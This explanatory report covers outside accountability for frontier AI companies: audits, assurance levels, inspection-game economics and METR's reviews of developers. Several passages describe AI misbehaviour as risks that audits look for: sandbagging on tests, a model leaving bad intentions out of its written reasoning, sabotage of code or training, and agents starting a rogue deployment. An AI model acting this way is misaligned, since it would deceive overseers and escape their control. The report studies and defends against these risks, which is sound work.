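# Outside Accountability for AI Companies: Audits, Oversight Boards, Investigations and Protection for Insiders

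## What outside accountability is and how it changes a company's incentives

Outside accountability for an AI company means that people outside it can find out what it does and impose consequences for poor conduct. The tools are independent audits, oversight boards with a defined power over the company, investigations after an incident, legal protection for employees who report danger and for researchers who test products uninvited, and pressure from insurers, customers and investors. These tools all existed before AI; accountants have long audited company books, for example, and laboratories have long certified electrical goods. Much of the current debate is about how far they can be applied to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

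### What outsiders cannot see

A frontier developer knows how it trained a model, which dangers it tested for, which tests went badly and who decided to release the model anyway. Outsiders mostly know only what the company chooses to publish, and companies have been publishing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scored developers on how much they disclose and found that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added new indicators in 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use the models after release and with what effects. The large American developers that belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle, and Wan guesses that they want to avoid ranking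 very low but gain nothing from ranking very high. Stanford HAI's summary of the index, *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, reported scores of 14 for both xAI and Midjourney and concluded that disclosure depends mainly on each company's own priorities.

Fuller disclosure would help but would not be enough. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that companies have good reason to keep some details confidential, such as how to break a safeguard, and that much of the rest means little without an expert to interpret it. Some systems are never released because the developer uses them only for its own research, so testing the public product will not reveal what they can do.

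The company also gains from speed. The managers who want to release a capable model before a rival does are the same people who judge whether it is too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, with pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. Buyers cannot easily correct for this. If customers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careful one pays for its safeguards while the other makes the same claims at lower cost, a problem economists call adverse selection.

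Companies have responded to public worry with pledges, many of them made at international conferences, and governments have responded with rules. A pledge gives critics something to hold the company to, but it gives nobody the means to check, and the company can drop it. According to a third-party review covered in NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. A day later, AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported on a ranking that placed Anthropic first but rated the industry as a whole inadequate. Direct regulation has more force. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities,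 and that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their usefulness for cyberattacks. But someone still has to be able to tell whether a company follows the rules. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do this alone at the industry's pace. They propose that private auditors examine the companies while governments set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones. Auditors in turn need a standard to audit against, whether a law or the company's own promise.

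### Verification, evaluation and audit

People use the terms "verification" and "evaluation" loosely, but the difference affects what can be concluded from a finding. Verification means checking whether something a company has said is true. Evaluation means testing a system or practice against a standard, whatever the company has said about it. Suppose a company announces that specialists spent 500 hours trying to make its new model help with a cyberattack. Checking the logs to see whether they did is verification, while attacking the model to measure how much it helps is evaluation. The company could pass either check and fail the other. For example, the specialists may have spent the full 500 hours on a model that is still dangerous.

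A third party is a person or organization that is neither the company nor its customer and has no stake in the result. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because assessors often depend on the company for access and sometimes for money.

An audit is verification and evaluation by a third party with access to non-public information, and it ends in a stated conclusion. Brundage and colleagues use nearly the same definition but add that the access must be deep and secure. They wrote that, by this standard, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. One of the few early exceptions was METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. An audit's assurance level is how much confidence it deserves, which depends on access, time and methods.

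### When skipping a safeguard pays

Discussions of deterrence usually start with the work of the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) argues that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. On this account, people offend because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, and no special psychology is needed to explain it.

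The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to bother with an expensive safeguard. Let S be what the company saves by skipping it, d the chance that somebody finds the lapse, e the chance that a finding has consequences, and L the loss that the company then suffers in fines, damages, cancelled contracts or a blocked release. A company that cares only about money, and is indifferent to risk as such, skips the safeguard when

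S > d × e × L

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains almost the same condition, in which firms comply with data-protection law only if compliance costs less than the probability of detection times the resulting losses. The extra term e is useful for AI companies because a tester who finds a serious fault may be bound by contract to keep quiet or may report it to people with no power to act, or the fault may break no rule.

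Consider a hypothetical company with S = $20 million, e = 0.5 and L = $500 million. If d is 0.05, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × $500 million = $12.5 million, which is less than S, so the company skips the safeguard. If d is 0.10, the expected loss is $25 million and the company complies. Its choice changes at d = 0.08, where the expected loss equals S.

Suppose two detectors, such as an auditor and an employee with a protected channel for reports, each have a 0.05 chance of catching the lapse. If they work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so d rises to 0.0975 and the expected loss to about $24.4 million. That is enough to make the company comply, though neither detector would be enough alone. This gain depends on their independence. If both would learn of the lapse from the same internal log, a gap in the log could make both miss it, and d would stay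 close to 0.05.

| Tool | Term it mainly moves | How |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | d | An auditor with non-public access looks for lapses before they do harm |
| Oversight board | e | Outsiders with a power to decide can act on a finding that managers would shelve |
| Incident investigation | d and e | Investigators establish a cause after the event and put it on record |
| Protection for employees who report | d | People who need not fear retaliation pass on what the documents omit |
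| Protection for outside researchers | d | More people test the product, and the company does not choose them |
| Insurers, customers and investors | L | Premiums, lost contracts and a lower share price turn a finding into a cost |

Because the terms are multiplied, the product is small if any one of them is very small. An excellent audit deters very little if nobody with authority reads it. In theory, doubling any one term has the same effect, but Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of punishment matters more than its size.

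Field evidence from workplace safety supports both raising d and raising L. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 California workplaces picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Relative to the others, the inspected sites had 9.4% lower injury rates (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and 26% lower injury costs. They found no sign that jobs, sales or company survival suffered. Because the workplaces were picked at random, this is unusually good evidence that inspection changes what companies do, although it doesn't show whether they acted because they feared another visit or because the inspection made them aware of a hazard.

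Publicity had an even larger effect per unit of effort. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began sending press releases to local media about violators with fines above a cutoff of roughly $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared what happened around facilities on either side of the cutoff, and found that one press release improved compliance at other facilities as much as 210 additional inspections would have. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, violations at facilities in the same industry within about five kilometres fell by 73%, and a former head of OSHA recalled company lawyers saying that their clients feared the press release more than the fine. So L includes substantial losses that no statute sets. The source of those losses is less clear. One flavourings manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week after its press release, but Johnson's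 evidence suggests that employers mostly wanted to avoid costly reactions from their own workers. An AI company could be exposed in both ways, because it needs large customers and scarce researchers. It is unknown whether the effect would be as large in an industry with a handful of leading firms that are already in the news every day.

An audit's chance of catching a deficiency depends on how much the auditor inspects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which the auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given deficiency is then 8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32 in one audit and 1 − 0.68³, or 0.686, over three annual audits. The paper recommends improving the detection rate and choosing controls by risk instead of adding auditors. The arithmetic supports choosing controls by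 risk more than it supports improving the detection rate. Perfect recognition would raise the chance for one audit only from 0.32 to 0.40, while inspecting all 20 controls would raise it to 0.80. The figure for three audits also assumes that the deficiency lasts all three years. A frontier developer may release several models in that time, and a lapse before one release may do its damage long before the second audit.

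The inequality covers only a company that knows it is skipping something. Developers also overlook dangers in good faith, and an outsider helps by finding these, without any threat. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by the British and American governments' AI institutes, which found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed.

### When the inspector also chooses

So far d has been a fixed number, like the chance of rain. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, objected to this assumption because inspectors, unlike the weather, respond to how people behave, and they relax when everyone complies. He called the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who planned as if he faced only nature until he saw another person's footprint.

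In the inspection game, a company chooses whether to violate a rule, and an inspector chooses whether to inspect. An undetected violation gains the company g. If the inspector inspects, the company keeps g but pays a penalty f. A company that complies gains nothing. An inspection costs the inspector k, and catching a violation averts harm worth h to the inspector. The penalty exceeds the gain (f > g), and the value of the averted harm exceeds the cost of inspecting (h > k).

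No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the company complies; but then inspection is a waste of money, so the inspector stops; but then the company violates, and the inspector comes back. What remains is an equilibrium in which each side acts unpredictably, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, give a compact derivation, with a reward for a successful catch in the place of h. If the inspector inspects at rate y, a violation is worth g − yf to the company, which is zero when

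y = g/f

If the company violates at rate x, an inspection is worth xh − k to the inspector, which is zero when

x = k/h

The penalty f affects how often the inspector inspects, but not how often the company violates. With the earlier numbers, g = $20 million and f = $250 million (the $500 million loss times the 50% chance that it follows), the inspection rate is 8%, the same threshold as before. If an inspection costs $1 million and the inspector values the averted harm at $10 million, the company violates 10% of the time. Doubling the penalty cuts the inspection rate to 4%, but the company still violates 10% of the time.

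Tsebelis applied the result to regulated industries and concluded that the way to reduce violations is to change the inspector's payoffs. Rewarding good behaviour fails for the same reason as punishing bad behaviour. But halving the cost of an inspection, or doubling what the inspector gains from catching a violation, halves the violation rate. For AI companies, this suggests looking less at the size of fines and more at whether auditors can get records easily and whether finding a serious problem helps or hurts their business.

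This result depends on three assumptions: an inspection always uncovers the violation, both sides know what is at stake for the other and respond accurately (although Tsebelis shows that trial and error leads to the same rates), and the inspector is always free not to inspect. The last assumption matters most. An inspector who is bound to a rate above g/f can end violations. Tsebelis thought that letting the inspector move first would change nothing, because the inspector would want to cut back once violations ended, but a binding commitment prevents this. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats such leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and is held to it, as a natural part of the subject. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a version in which an inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period and commits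 in advance to a random schedule. The inspected party then acts legally as long as visits remain. Under commitment, a heavy penalty is useful again because it secures compliance with fewer visits.

A law or contract that fixes audits in advance therefore has an advantage over an agency that inspects when it sees fit. But as von Stengel's model shows, the inspected party can count the visits and has nothing to fear after the last one, so the inspector must hold visits in reserve. With one visit to use over two periods, and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, the inspector's best plan is to visit in the first period only one time in three.

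Real people do not behave quite as the equilibrium predicts. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play the game for money in a laboratory, half as potential thieves and half as inspectors, under a low and a high penalty. In theory, the higher penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Instead, inspections fell by less than predicted and theft also fell, so the penalty did deter. Rauhut and Junker's explanation is that the players did not calculate enough to behave as the theory predicts. This is only modest reassurance about AI companies, because a company with a legal department and billions at stake may come closer to the theory than volunteers playing for a few euros.

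Ishikawa and Fontanari also find that the penalty can affect violations, but for a different reason. They simulate finite populations in which players copy whoever did better, and chance can eliminate violations permanently. High penalties make this more likely, but surprisingly, so do penalties barely above the gain from a violation. Penalties in between work worst. When inspectors are very scarce, however, the penalty again has no effect, and the outcome depends on how common violations were at the start. If violations were rare, inspectors stopped inspecting and violators took over. A model of many players imitating one another fits a few large AI developers poorly, but the result for scarce inspectors is worrying because the field has few qualified auditors.

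### Where the calculation fails

A company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a skipped safeguard could lead to $200 billion of damage and the company's assets come to $20 billion. L cannot exceed $20 billion, whatever a court awards, and other people bear the remaining nine-tenths of the harm. With d at 0.05 and e at 0.5, the expected loss is at most $500 million, and a higher fine would not raise it. Compulsory insurance could in principle bring the other $180 billion into the company's calculation, but Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether because they can't price it. For the largest dangers, deterrence therefore has to come from d and e, preferably through people who can find the lapse and stop the release before any harm occurs.

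The saving S can also be far larger than the price of the safeguard. If the safeguard in the $20 million example also delays a release by a month, and a month's lead over rivals is worth $300 million, S rises to $320 million. Even if detection were certain, the expected loss would be only 0.5 × $500 million = $250 million, so the company would skip the safeguard knowing that it would be caught. The inspection game then no longer has its mixed equilibrium, because the gain exceeds the expected loss. Tsebelis describes the same outcome for economic sanctions, which countries always defy when the sanctions are too weak to outweigh the benefit of defiance.

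One response is heavier penalties, up to the ceiling just described, and the other is to shrink the lead. If every rival has to wait the same month, waiting doesn't change anyone's place, and S falls back towards $20 million. This is why *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage's announcement of a nonprofit that promotes such audits, calls for competitors to be able to trust that they all follow common standards, "so no one can get ahead by cutting corners". Voluntary audits can have the opposite effect, because if only the responsible developers accept the cost and delay, they fall behind and the weakest firms remain unexamined.

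Finally, the company has some control over d. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) modeled offenders who spend effort on hiding what they do. Their examples come from price-fixing cartels, whose members used private email accounts and unregistered phones, did not involve their secretaries, and met abroad. Higher penalties make hiding more worthwhile. In the running example, doubling the loss to $1 billion raises the expected loss at d = 0.10 from $25 million to $50 million. But if concealment then lowered d to 0.03, the expected loss would be only $15 million, and a company that had been complying would go back to skipping the safeguard.

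An AI company may be able to avoid scrutiny without lying or concealing anything, because much of the evidence about a model's dangers exists only if the developer runs the test and writes down the result. A manager who expects auditors, courts or journalists to read the file has a reason to skip the test or to discuss the result without recording it. Outsiders can push back by asking which tests are missing, requiring records and talking to staff. But this work is slow and expensive, and Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that an audit that could rule out serious deception by the company was not yet feasible.

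## How an audit of an AI company is carried out

There is no settled procedure for auditing a frontier developer, so any description has to rely on a proposal. The most detailed is the plan Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes the plan's more demanding audits as the widest in scope that anyone has called for. The plan borrows heavily from financial auditing. Some of its steps are already in use, and others need technology that does not exist yet.

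### Scope

The auditor and the company first agree on which risks to examine. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories. Intentional misuse covers using a model to do harm, such as attacking computer networks, developing biological weapons or committing fraud. Unintended system behavior covers harm that neither the developer nor the user wanted, such as an AI agent permanently deleting critical files. Information security covers sabotage and the theft of models or user data. Emergent social phenomena covers harms that arise from people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm.

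They compared this list with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms. The list covered every incident except those that did little damage or did not involve frontier systems, such as those with self-driving cars. This is somewhat reassuring, but a catalogue of past incidents can't show whether the list covers dangers that have not yet caused any. They deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are narrower still and do not include the social harms, so an auditor who checked compliance with only those two laws could ignore a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

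Under the plan, auditors also examine the company as a whole, because they can assess one part correctly and still misjudge the danger. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways of making it.

- **Unexamined models.** A developer has many models besides its flagship, including research versions, previews for partners and copies adapted for one customer. The best-known model may also be the best behaved.
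- **Changed configurations.** The same model becomes more dangerous if the company gives it a new tool, loosens a filter or changes which requests go to which model. Auditors who tested last month's settings may know little about today's product.
- **Safe parts combined unsafely.** A model may refuse a harmful request in one chat but help a user who splits the job across several chats. The opposite also happens, when strong controls keep a worrying model fairly safe.
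- **Weak internal security.** A company may defend its public product well and store the model itself carelessly. A thief who copies the model can run it without any of the safeguards. At least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

Auditors look at computing hardware and governance as well as at models. A company that cannot account for how it used its chips may have trained a model it did not disclose, or it may not know what its staff are doing. Governance means who decides what, and under what pressure, and knowing this helps auditors judge how far to trust the documents they receive.

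### Criteria

Auditors can take their criteria from laws, international standards, common industry practice and the company's own promises, but Brundage and colleagues concede that no set of criteria for frontier AI is both accepted and detailed enough. A company's promises make a poor standard on their own, because a company that promised only to think about safety before each release would pass easily. The plan therefore combines verification with evaluation.

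A contract then sets out the aims of the audit and each side's duties. Ideally the auditor writes down the questions, measures and pass marks before testing begins, so that nobody can change the pass mark after seeing the score. The auditor should still be free to choose the methods and widen the inquiry if something unexpected turns up.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own trade body, sees a more modest role for outsiders. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions. Confirmation means checking the developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing their design or following the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. Robustness means testing the same safety claims by different methods, including attacks on the safeguards. Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or extra staff for its own testing. Confirmation resembles verification, and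 robustness resembles evaluation. Supplementation is useful, but it is closer to consultancy than to auditing because the outsider helps produce the work that an auditor would judge.

The Forum's report is narrow partly because, as it states, it does not cover broader auditing. But it also differs from Brundage and colleagues on how much control developers should have. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them, based on what they expect to learn, and give them "only the minimum information necessary". Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough to satisfy a sceptical outsider, with an independent mediator to settle disputes.

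### Access

Specialists describe access to a model with terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, auditors can send the system inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer can. Gray-box access adds some of the model's internal information, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities from which it picks each word. White-box access covers the whole model, including the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activations (the values that pass through the network as it works). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) added the term "outside-the-box" for access to the surrounding material: code, training data, documents and internal test results.

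They argue against relying on outside queries for several reasons. A finite number of queries can show that a system has a failure but, without further assumptions, cannot show that it has none. Auditors also cannot tell from the outputs which component produced them. If the system refuses a request, the model may have refused it, or a separate filter may have blocked it before it reached the model. The choice of questions also affects the result, and a developer that knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

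Auditors who only query a model may also miss abilities that training has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it (training it further) on a small number of harmful examples. Auditors who can fine-tune a model can look for these suppressed abilities.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for pandering, while one with white-box access can also check whether the model's internal activations reveal if the user is conservative or liberal. If the auditor finds no trace of the distinction there, the model is unlikely to be acting on it. This is better evidence than a set of conversations with no pandering, but it depends on the search being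 good enough, and the researchers acknowledge that the methods are imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum for any informative audit, because it yields evidence about the actual system, is easy to repeat and works whatever the system's internal design. It also carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with the view of Casper's group that black-box testing alone is not enough.

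How much the deeper access helps depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used small neural networks to simulate auditors, and varied the networks' size, how much of a model they could see and how many queries they could make. More queries and computing power mattered more than access for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in the answer to a different question. When the simulated auditors tried to detect lies by language models, seeing one internal layer helped a great deal and seeing further layers added little. More access sometimes did not help if the lies were of a kind that the auditor had not trained on. The first two tasks used small classifiers made for the experiment, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier models.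 But the results suggest that a company that refuses deep access could sometimes compensate by allowing auditors more queries and computing power, unless the worry is that the company itself is cheating.

Companies' main objection to deep access is that secrets may leak. Casper and colleagues suggest interfaces that run an auditor's analysis without releasing the weights, confidentiality contracts like those in finance, and secure rooms on the company's premises. International inspectors already work on site at nuclear facilities. Auditors need to keep their tests secret too, because a company that can watch the tests can prepare for them next time. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out secure hardware that keeps each side's secrets from the other, but Brundage and colleagues report that these trials involved only small models that were not in commercial use.

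Some argue that if a company refuses access without good reason, auditors should infer that the withheld evidence is unfavorable, as financial auditors do. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) makes this a rule in its prototype rating scheme. If auditors can't rate part of the work because they lack access, that stage of the system's life cycle gets the lowest of four ratings, and so does the whole system. A company therefore can't improve its rating by withholding its worst records.

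### Tests and interviews

Auditors test a system with private sets of questions and red-team it, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses. They may ask for a version with the safeguards removed, to learn how much harm the system could do if the safeguards failed. They also rerun some of the company's tests. The Frontier Model Forum reports that this often exposes coding errors, or results that change when someone rewords a question slightly.

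A test can run correctly and still measure the wrong thing. The Forum gives the example of a test of knowledge about pathogens, which may measure general microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. Models can also distort results by sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. If a company trains its next model on the auditor's questions, that model's good scores will mean little. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep or train on test material, and suggest that auditors plant marker data in it to detect any breach later.

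Auditors need to interview employees because documents mostly describe how a company is supposed to work. They compare what employees say happened with release checklists, decision records and logs of staff concerns. For example, a checklist may have every signature, but the last engineer to sign may explain that nobody seriously considered delaying the launch.

### Corrections, reports and expiry

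The company sees a draft of the findings and can correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditors missed and respond to their preliminary conclusions. The auditors record its objections and how they dealt with them, and an arbitrator can settle any remaining disputes. The company may also fix problems before publication. This is good for safety, but the public report may then show no problems even if the draft described serious ones. Outsiders need to know what the auditors originally found if they want to judge the company's habits and not only its current product.

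The final report states the audit's scope and any exclusions, the assurance level, the auditor's conclusions and reservations, the reasoning behind them, and the recommended fixes. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full text to the board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other employees and government bodies could see a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

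An audit's conclusion holds only for the system that the auditors examined. They should therefore specify the model version, the safety settings and the way the company offers the product, and list the changes that would require a new review. Governance changes slowly, so auditors might review it once or twice a year. A new training run, release or serious incident would prompt its own review, while software would continuously monitor the product for changes in behavior. When an important assumption fails, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until someone has checked. Deciding what counts as important is difficult. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but AI auditors have not agreed on any.

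### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it. The last column gives their view of each level's feasibility in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What auditors can detect or rule out | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, with filters on or off; written reasoning; a few internal documents | Private tests, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Yes, after early pilots |
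| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of logs; safety documents; staff across several departments | Rerunning company tests, extensive red-teaming, checking that the tested model is the one in use | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision; relevant internal messages | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Not yet; possibly early 2027 |
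| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; physical facilities and hardware | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, attacks on the monitoring tools | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Not yet; possibly late 2027 |

A reader of an audit report should know what the auditors took on trust. At AAL-1, auditors mostly believe what the company tells them. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report was among the first audits at this level. At AAL-2, auditors rely on direct evidence but assume their samples are representative and nobody is deceiving them. At AAL-3, they still assume that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 is meant to convince even a rival government, for instance if the United States and China agreed on common safety rules.

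Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate the cost at roughly $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. They stress that these figures are very uncertain. Time may be a bigger obstacle than money, because a company may replace a model before an AAL-2 audit of it is finished.

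### An example: a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests

Suppose a company says that a filter blocks at least 99% of dangerous requests to its model. An auditor draws 300 requests at random from a large pool of dangerous ones, and the filter blocks them all. If the filter really let 1% through, the chance of this clean result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. With a higher failure rate, the chance would be lower still. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The margin is thin. A single failure among the 300 would have raised the upper limit to about 1.6%, and the test would no longer have supported the company's claim. To support a claim of 99.9%, the auditor would need about 3,000 requests without a failure.

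The result applies only to requests like those in the pool. If the company built the pool from requests its filter had already caught, the test is circular.

Skilled attackers are a more serious problem, because they do not pick requests at random but reword a request until it gets through. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The company's claim can therefore be true even if the filter fails to stop a patient person. Blocking accounts after repeated attempts might help, but that is a separate safeguard for the auditor to test. The 300 requests also do not cover a partner's version of the product that has no filter, or a change that the company makes next week.

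At AAL-1, auditors could add some red-teaming and switch the filter off to see what the model would have answered. At AAL-2, they could rerun the test behind the 99% figure and find out whether the company had reported only its best result. They would also confirm that customers get the same filter and ask staff whether anyone has an exemption. At AAL-3, they could use the filter's inner workings to search for requests that slip past it, and they would see when someone loosened it in any product. At AAL-4, they would look for a hidden copy of the model running with no filter. Even then, they could not rule out an attack that nobody has thought of, and the system might be capable of worse failures than any they found.

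### The box-ticking objection

Critics of auditing fear that it will turn into box-ticking. Once a company knows what auditors measure, it has a reason to improve those measurements and neglect the underlying danger, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Formal standards can also take years to revise, while AI capabilities change within months. Financial auditing shows that the worry is reasonable. Brundage and colleagues report that the American body that oversees financial auditors has repeatedly criticised them, after inspections, for a box-checking approach that risks missing systemic problems.

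Existing AI certificates leave a lot unchecked. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues point out that its auditors check whether management processes exist, but not whether staff understand what they are building. They find a similar gap in AEF-1, a voluntary checklist for outside evaluators, because it does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who created the system.

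Brundage and colleagues propose keeping an audit's goals fixed while letting its methods change. Auditors would have to reach a stated outcome, such as good evidence that a safeguard withstands attack, but they would choose their own tests and follow up unexpected findings. A supervisory body would inspect their work and could withdraw their accreditation. The proposal is sensible but incomplete. The researchers admit that loose standards encourage companies to shop for a lenient auditor and auditors to cut corners. It also matters more who chooses and pays the auditor when an audit depends more on the auditor's judgment.

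Bodkin and colleagues propose a check that would be harder to reduce to form-filling. An auditor would pick a piece of research or engineering and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. They propose this because AI now writes at least three-quarters of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No published assurance scheme for frontier AI yet includes this check. A team could study for the interview, but that would serve the check's purpose, because the team would have to study its own system. Passing would not prove the system safe, since people can understand a design thoroughly and still misjudge its dangers.

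## What outside assessors have been allowed to see and publish

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023. It used to insist that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight, though some people had come to think of it as the industry's auditor. It ran its early trials under nondisclosure agreements and without the access that a proper evaluation needed.

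Outside testing then mostly meant trying out a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5, in 2025, it arranged tests of long unsupervised tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. The testers used their own methods but relied on many assumptions they had not checked. For example, a low score on a dangerous task means little if the developer has trained the model to hide the skill or withholds a more capable setup. METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of such assumptions to confirm or deny. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR still had only the company's word for them, but specific answers give an assessor something to check.

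### A second opinion on Anthropic's risk report

METR next examined a company's reasoning as well as its model. Anthropic had argued in a report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, such as planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training of later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what Anthropic shared from August that year: the unredacted report, an internal team's critique of it, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy.

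The checklist was useful here. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which makes its reasoning poor evidence of what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic seems not to have known this when it first answered, and nothing suggests that it lied. Nobody outside the company could have found out by querying the model.

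METR had less success checking other answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's replies. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was consistent with the checklist. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into each model.

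METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might act on bad aims by habit, without spelling them out in its reasoning, though it thought this unlikely. METR was confident partly because the model's abilities were limited, so the same evidence would have been less reassuring for a stronger model. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, because Anthropic had dealt with many of them. METR published both sets of numbers, so readers could see that the first version of the report had been weaker.

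Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and the review led to no changes. The two organizations had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaked secrets and would not judge the conclusions. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in Anthropic's own report, and METR found them small and justified.

A favorable review is little evidence of whether a company would tolerate an unfavorable one. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized the section of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that automates AI research, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its models were used. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge such things. This is the best evidence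 from these early reviews that the arrangement could survive criticism, although METR was disputing an argument and not reporting misconduct.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examined the companies rather than a model about to go on sale. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information on how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run on their own without any human knowing or permitting it. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts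 to find and shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only small corrections and additions in response. This process was more independent than the earlier reviews.

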